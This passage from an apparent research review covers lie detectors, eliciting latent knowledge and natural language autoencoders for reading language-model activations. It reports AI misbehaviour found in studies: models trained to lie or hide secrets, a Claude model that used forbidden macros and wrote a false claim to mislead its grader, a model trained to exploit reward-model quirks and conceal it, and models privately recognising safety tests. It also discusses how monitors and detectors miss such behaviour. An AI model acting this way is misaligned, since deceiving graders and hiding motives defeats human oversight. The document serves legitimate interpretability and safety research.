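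The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, pushing the activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The remedy also requires labelled examples of lies, which investigators won't have if the model has never been caught lying.

### What existing probes pick up

Probes from earlier research similarly confuse truth with following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, including the Did-You-Lie probe (AUROC 0.141) and the paper's version of the Apollo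 probe (0.170). The one probe that did not make this mistake ranked true and false answers almost or entirely backwards on two of the other tests.

The same study had models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. Most probes did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. But the true and false answers had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and the Apollo probe's from 0.862 to 0.438.

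These low scores may not be failures. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, because a false answer can harm users whatever character the model is playing. But someone who believes the Earth is flat would be lying if they said it was round. A detector that tracked what the model took to be true in the conversation might also rank the round-Earth answer as more deceptive.

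Their own probe scored 0.976 in this setting. Its training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that obeying meant answering falsely. It also scored 1.000 on the brackets test, which is less surprising because they had designed the training data to remove this confusion. They expect other confusions to remain.

A reply's wording can also reveal that it is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Llama 3.3 70B denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies, but not in most of its honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

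They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave 78 of these as lies and 112 honestly. To find a direction for knowledge, they used questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793, only slightly better than the 0.73 or so that random directions reached. The method also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

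This is close to the test a lie detector should pass, since the words are identical and only the model's knowledge should differ. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction might reflect a difference between the questions rather than whether the model is lying.

### Catching lies without too many false alarms

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful. Most of what a model says is presumably honest, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues set the cutoffs of six detectors so that each flagged 1% of the honest answers in every dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

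Suppose a company runs that detector on 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. It catches 47 lies but also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest replies, or 999. Fewer than one in twenty flagged replies are lies.

A probe can rank cases very well and still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of falsification cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC measures the ranking across all cases, whereas the false-alarm rate depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores. The agent was Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore could not have read Gemini's beliefs and must have detected something in the transcripts.

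Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that detectors can be one tool among many, for example to help choose which conversations to investigate. The *strong hope* is that detectors can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". They conclude that the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is well out of reach with current methods. The numbers above support this, because reading about a thousand flagged replies to find 47 lies is tedious but possible, while a reply that the detector doesn't flag could easily be one of the 53 lies it missed.

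Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that misleads people with true statements, as Mr Bronston did. Berger asked three small models questions such as what a hippopotamus eats, and let them choose between an honest answer, a false one, and one that was true but misleading. The misleading answer about the hippopotamus was "Most african predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras." When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the true but misleading answer in 74 of 97 cases.

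Truth probes trained on plain statements flagged 79% to 84% of the lies, but only 47% to 57% of the misleading truths. They also flagged 18% to 28% of the honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probes on short dialogues instead, they flagged 64% to 82% of the misleading truths and 5% to 19% of the honest answers. These probes are more useful for catching deception, but they no longer detect only falsehood, because misleading truths, such as the statement about African predators, aren't false.

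## Can they draw out what a model knows but does not say?

A lie detector can only mark an answer as suspect. Getting the right answer out of the model would be more useful, especially on questions that people can't check themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem, called ELK for short, with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

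An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

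The search might therefore find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond but the camera keeps showing a picture of it, so the predicted footage looks perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent, in some form, that something happens to the camera. The owner would reject the plan if they had this information. The predictor outputs only footage, and that footage is accurate, so it has made no false statement.

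The obvious solution is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can train it on simple plans, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers are also true for complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

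| What happens | Can people label it? | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A thief covers the camera with an obvious fake picture, then takes it | yes | no | no |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably, then takes it | no | no | yes |

The training data can contain only cases like the first three rows. Both reporters answer all of those correctly, so they have the same loss and the data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some examples, the simulator has the lower loss. For example, if 3 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 because it makes the same mistakes, while a perfect translator matches only 997.

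### Two remedies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation where the method would still fail. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. It counts only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing it is wrong.

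One proposal is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some of these training examples wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands.

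Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the simulator takes 100 units to describe and the translator takes 20, the penalty favours the translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on how people think, but the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms instead of objects, for example, the dictionary has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault. If that takes 300 units, the penalty favours the simulator. (All these numbers are invented.)

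They also considered penalising reporters that give conflicting answers about similar situations, but a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

None of this shows that ordinary training *would* produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would become a translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They study worst cases because they want a method that keeps working as models become more capable than the people checking them.

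Contrast-Consistent Search was an early attempt to do without labels altogether, although its loss can't distinguish the truth from what some simulated person believes.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To test methods on a real model, researchers need cases where it says something false and they know the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers trained probes on prompts without Bob, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them on prompts with Bob.

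The model's answers had a lower AUROC with Bob than without him, and the researchers measured how much of this gap each probe closed. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer. It closed 89% of the gap, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. Probes worked especially well in the middle layers, where the signal for the truth was often independent of the answer the model gave. The probes in the game of allies and rivals may have done so much worse partly because their readings, which were almost perfectly reversed, came from the last layer.

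The 75% is encouraging because the owner of the vault would also have to train on easy questions and test on hard ones. But the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a human simulator gets every training example right. A probe that tracked what Bob would be told could not have done well in training, because the labels were right and his answers are often wrong. The main wrong signal these probes could have learned was the answer the model was about to give, which matched the truth throughout training, and they mostly avoided it.

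Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the diamond report, has a less ambitious goal than translation. It aims to separate cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that tampering will only make it look that way. A detector like this would not have to explain what had happened. Mallen and colleagues tried an anomaly detector on their models, and it picked out the untruthful cases with an AUROC of about 0.95. Every untruthful case involved Bob, though, so this doesn't show that the detector would work without such a clear trigger.

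### Secrets that models use but deny

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that act on a fact while denying that they know it. They trained three families:

- **Taboo** models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from the hints.
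- **Side constraint** models receive an extra instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. They obey it, for example by replying in Polish or in three sentences, but won't reveal what it says.
- **User gender** models give advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man), but say they have no information about the user's gender.

The models had clearly learned the secret, since they did about as well on new tasks that depended on it as an untrained model that had the secret in its prompt.

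A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. It was given the kind of secret to look for, such as the user's gender, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the output of one elicitation method. Some methods used only the model's text. In a *prefill* attack, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead, because the training to keep secrets may apply only when the model writes as the assistant.

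Other methods used the activations. The *logit lens* converts activations from a middle layer into scores for the next word, as if that layer were the last. Sparse autoencoders identify which features are active. The researchers also added random noise to the activations to try to disrupt whatever keeps the model from revealing the secret.

On ordinary requests, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original model mostly didn't help, so the methods were picking up what the new training had added. But when the researchers asked about the secret directly, the prefill methods did better than any internal method. With prefill, the auditor found the secret more than 90% of the time for side constraints and for gender, where guessing would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, though prefill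 did better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Starting the model's sentence for it was more effective than looking inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret. In those cases, the activations may not contain the secret in a form that these methods can read. Similarly, the contents of Box 1 became readable only once the model needed them. When its sentence starts with "My secret is:", the model needs the secret to continue.

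The internal methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the same study. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which left strong traces of the secret throughout the models' activations. After they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the internal methods lost much of their advantage on the Taboo models. Results from other narrowly trained model organisms may be too optimistic for the same reason.

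Prefill's success also depends on how these models learned to keep secrets. They went through a single round of training on examples, and nobody trained them to keep the secret when someone else wrote the start of their reply. Even when prefill works, it produces a likely ending to a sentence, so if the researchers hadn't already known that the word was "gold", they would have needed some other reason to trust the answer.

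### How an activation becomes a paragraph

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a few short passages describing whatever an activation contains, whereas the logit lens gives isolated words and a probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it describes.

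The first copy, the *verbalizer*, gets a prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation inserted in place of a token's embedding. It outputs a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers. The closer this list is to the original activation, the better the description must have been.

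Suppose the original activation is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads the reconstructor to output (0.8, 0.6), which has a squared distance from the original of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Another leads it to output (1, 0), with a squared distance of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its outputs closer to the originals. After training, the NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with none for always guessing the average activation.

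This training signal doesn't require anyone to know what the activation means or whether anything the model represents is true, so it doesn't need the labelled examples that caused the problem with the vault.

In early attempts the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text, asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained the verbalizer to produce those answers from the matching activations. This alone captured 30% to 40% of the variation. But the verbalizer then begins by imitating Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's thoughts, which is uncomfortably close to the human simulator. Later training should correct a wrong guess, but only if the correction helps the reconstructor.

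The reward also doesn't require the words to have their usual meaning, so the two copies could develop a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something else. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

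They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit concerned only the reward, so this result is decent evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

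### Suspicions that the model kept to itself

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

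To find out how common such suspicions are, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of many replies. They counted a reply as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude did not mention a suspicion in any of them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

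Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect its suspicions. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, and pushed the model's activations along a direction linked to awareness of tests. The measure mostly moved as expected. For example, realistic rewriting left it equal or lower on all eleven tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

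Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look, because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can probably recognise a benchmark too. If an activation represents a chemistry question in the style of an exam, the verbalizer might add that the question comes from a test, whether or not the original model represented it that way. Making the question more realistic would then lower the measure without any change in whether the original model represented it as a test. The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer could add conclusions that aren't in the activation, although they think this is less likely than with a method that is given the whole conversation. Pushing the activations provides better evidence because it leaves the original prompt unchanged.

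The percentages are also hard to interpret. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per reply, so a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of replies if the errors were independent. The NLA also misses awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than Claude expressed openly. Fifty tokens is a small sample of replies thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to an explicit suspicion often gave descriptions that didn't mention it. Finding no suspicion with the NLA is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

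A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to an ordinary mismatch between a statement and an internal representation. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's own text contained nothing like this. Anyone could see from the code that the statement was false. The NLA added a possible motive, which is harder to confirm.

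### Made-up details

NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. When Claude was writing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared only once. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

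False details shouldn't help the reconstructor recover the activation, and on average, deleting a true claim did hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference varied too much to settle individual cases, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Training apparently penalizes the verbalizer very little for inventing a detail such as a jacket.

People can catch the jacket by reading the poem, but they can't check a claim that Claude suspects a trick in the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* argues that even a bizarre description can't be proved false. If an NLA describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the description is unlikely to reflect the model's computation, but nobody knows the computation well enough to rule it out.

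Researchers therefore have to look for other evidence. They found some after an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Other people could check those examples without trusting the NLA.

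It did this less reliably in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the systems used to score AI replies have odd preferences, such as recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the odd preferences but not the idea that connected them.

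### Asking the activation a question

An *activation oracle* also receives an activation and replies in words, but it answers a specific question, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activation. For instance, if that text told the model to talk about quantum mechanics, they can ask the oracle what the model will talk about.

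An auditor can ask an oracle about a specific belief, which is useful because an NLA's output may never mention it. But an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might answer yes because the question itself makes that plausible. It is better evidence if Russian comes up in an NLA's output, since nobody asked about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained it with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Oracles trained from an NLA's verbalizer were better than those trained from the ordinary model, but starting from a model that had learned to reproduce the text before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute. The researchers used only one narrow set of training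 questions, so better oracles are probably possible.

NLAs are also impractical to run on every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, because they write hundreds of tokens about each one. But Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read in the text.

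### When nobody can label the hard cases

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the hidden knowledge themselves, so they have reliable labels only for secrets that people can devise. Each method's output could also reflect something other than what the model knows.

| Method | Source of the training answers | What it might report instead |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on quirky models | correct answers to questions people can check | the answer the model is about to give |
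| Prefill | none | a likely way to finish the sentence |
| Activation oracles | the text behind each activation | an answer that the question makes plausible |
| NLAs | guesses by another model, then reconstruction | a plausible description of the text |

Activation oracles are most like the reporter in the vault, and have the same weakness. NLAs go furthest towards removing this weakness, because most of their training doesn't depend on human judgements. But they don't answer the owner's question about the diamond, because they produce a general description that may not mention it and may include false details.

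Whether success on easy cases should carry over to hard ones depends on what makes them hard. Some questions are hard only because they take more work. People who can add three-digit numbers also know what would make an answer correct for ten-digit numbers, and they wouldn't be confidently wrong about it. The 75% that Mallen and colleagues recovered on harder questions is evidence that success carries over in cases like this.

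The tampered camera is different because people would be sure of the wrong answer. Suppose we think training is equally likely to produce the translator or the simulator, and the reporter then passes 10,000 easy tests. Either one would have passed them all, so the odds are still even. I don't think passing any number of additional easy tests should make the owner more confident.

Researchers could learn more by replacing the viewer with a weak judge, such as a small model that sees only part of the evidence. They would train a reporter on cases the judge gets right, then test it on cases where the judge is fooled but the researchers are not. If reporters kept giving the true answer across many tasks, that would be a reason to expect training to produce translators. The test would still cover only blind spots that people can understand.

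A causal intervention could distinguish a translator from a simulator more directly. If researchers changed the predictor's representation of where the diamond is but kept the predicted footage the same, a translator's answer should change and a simulator's shouldn't. But they would first have to find that representation, which is most of the original problem if the model doesn't represent the world in human terms.
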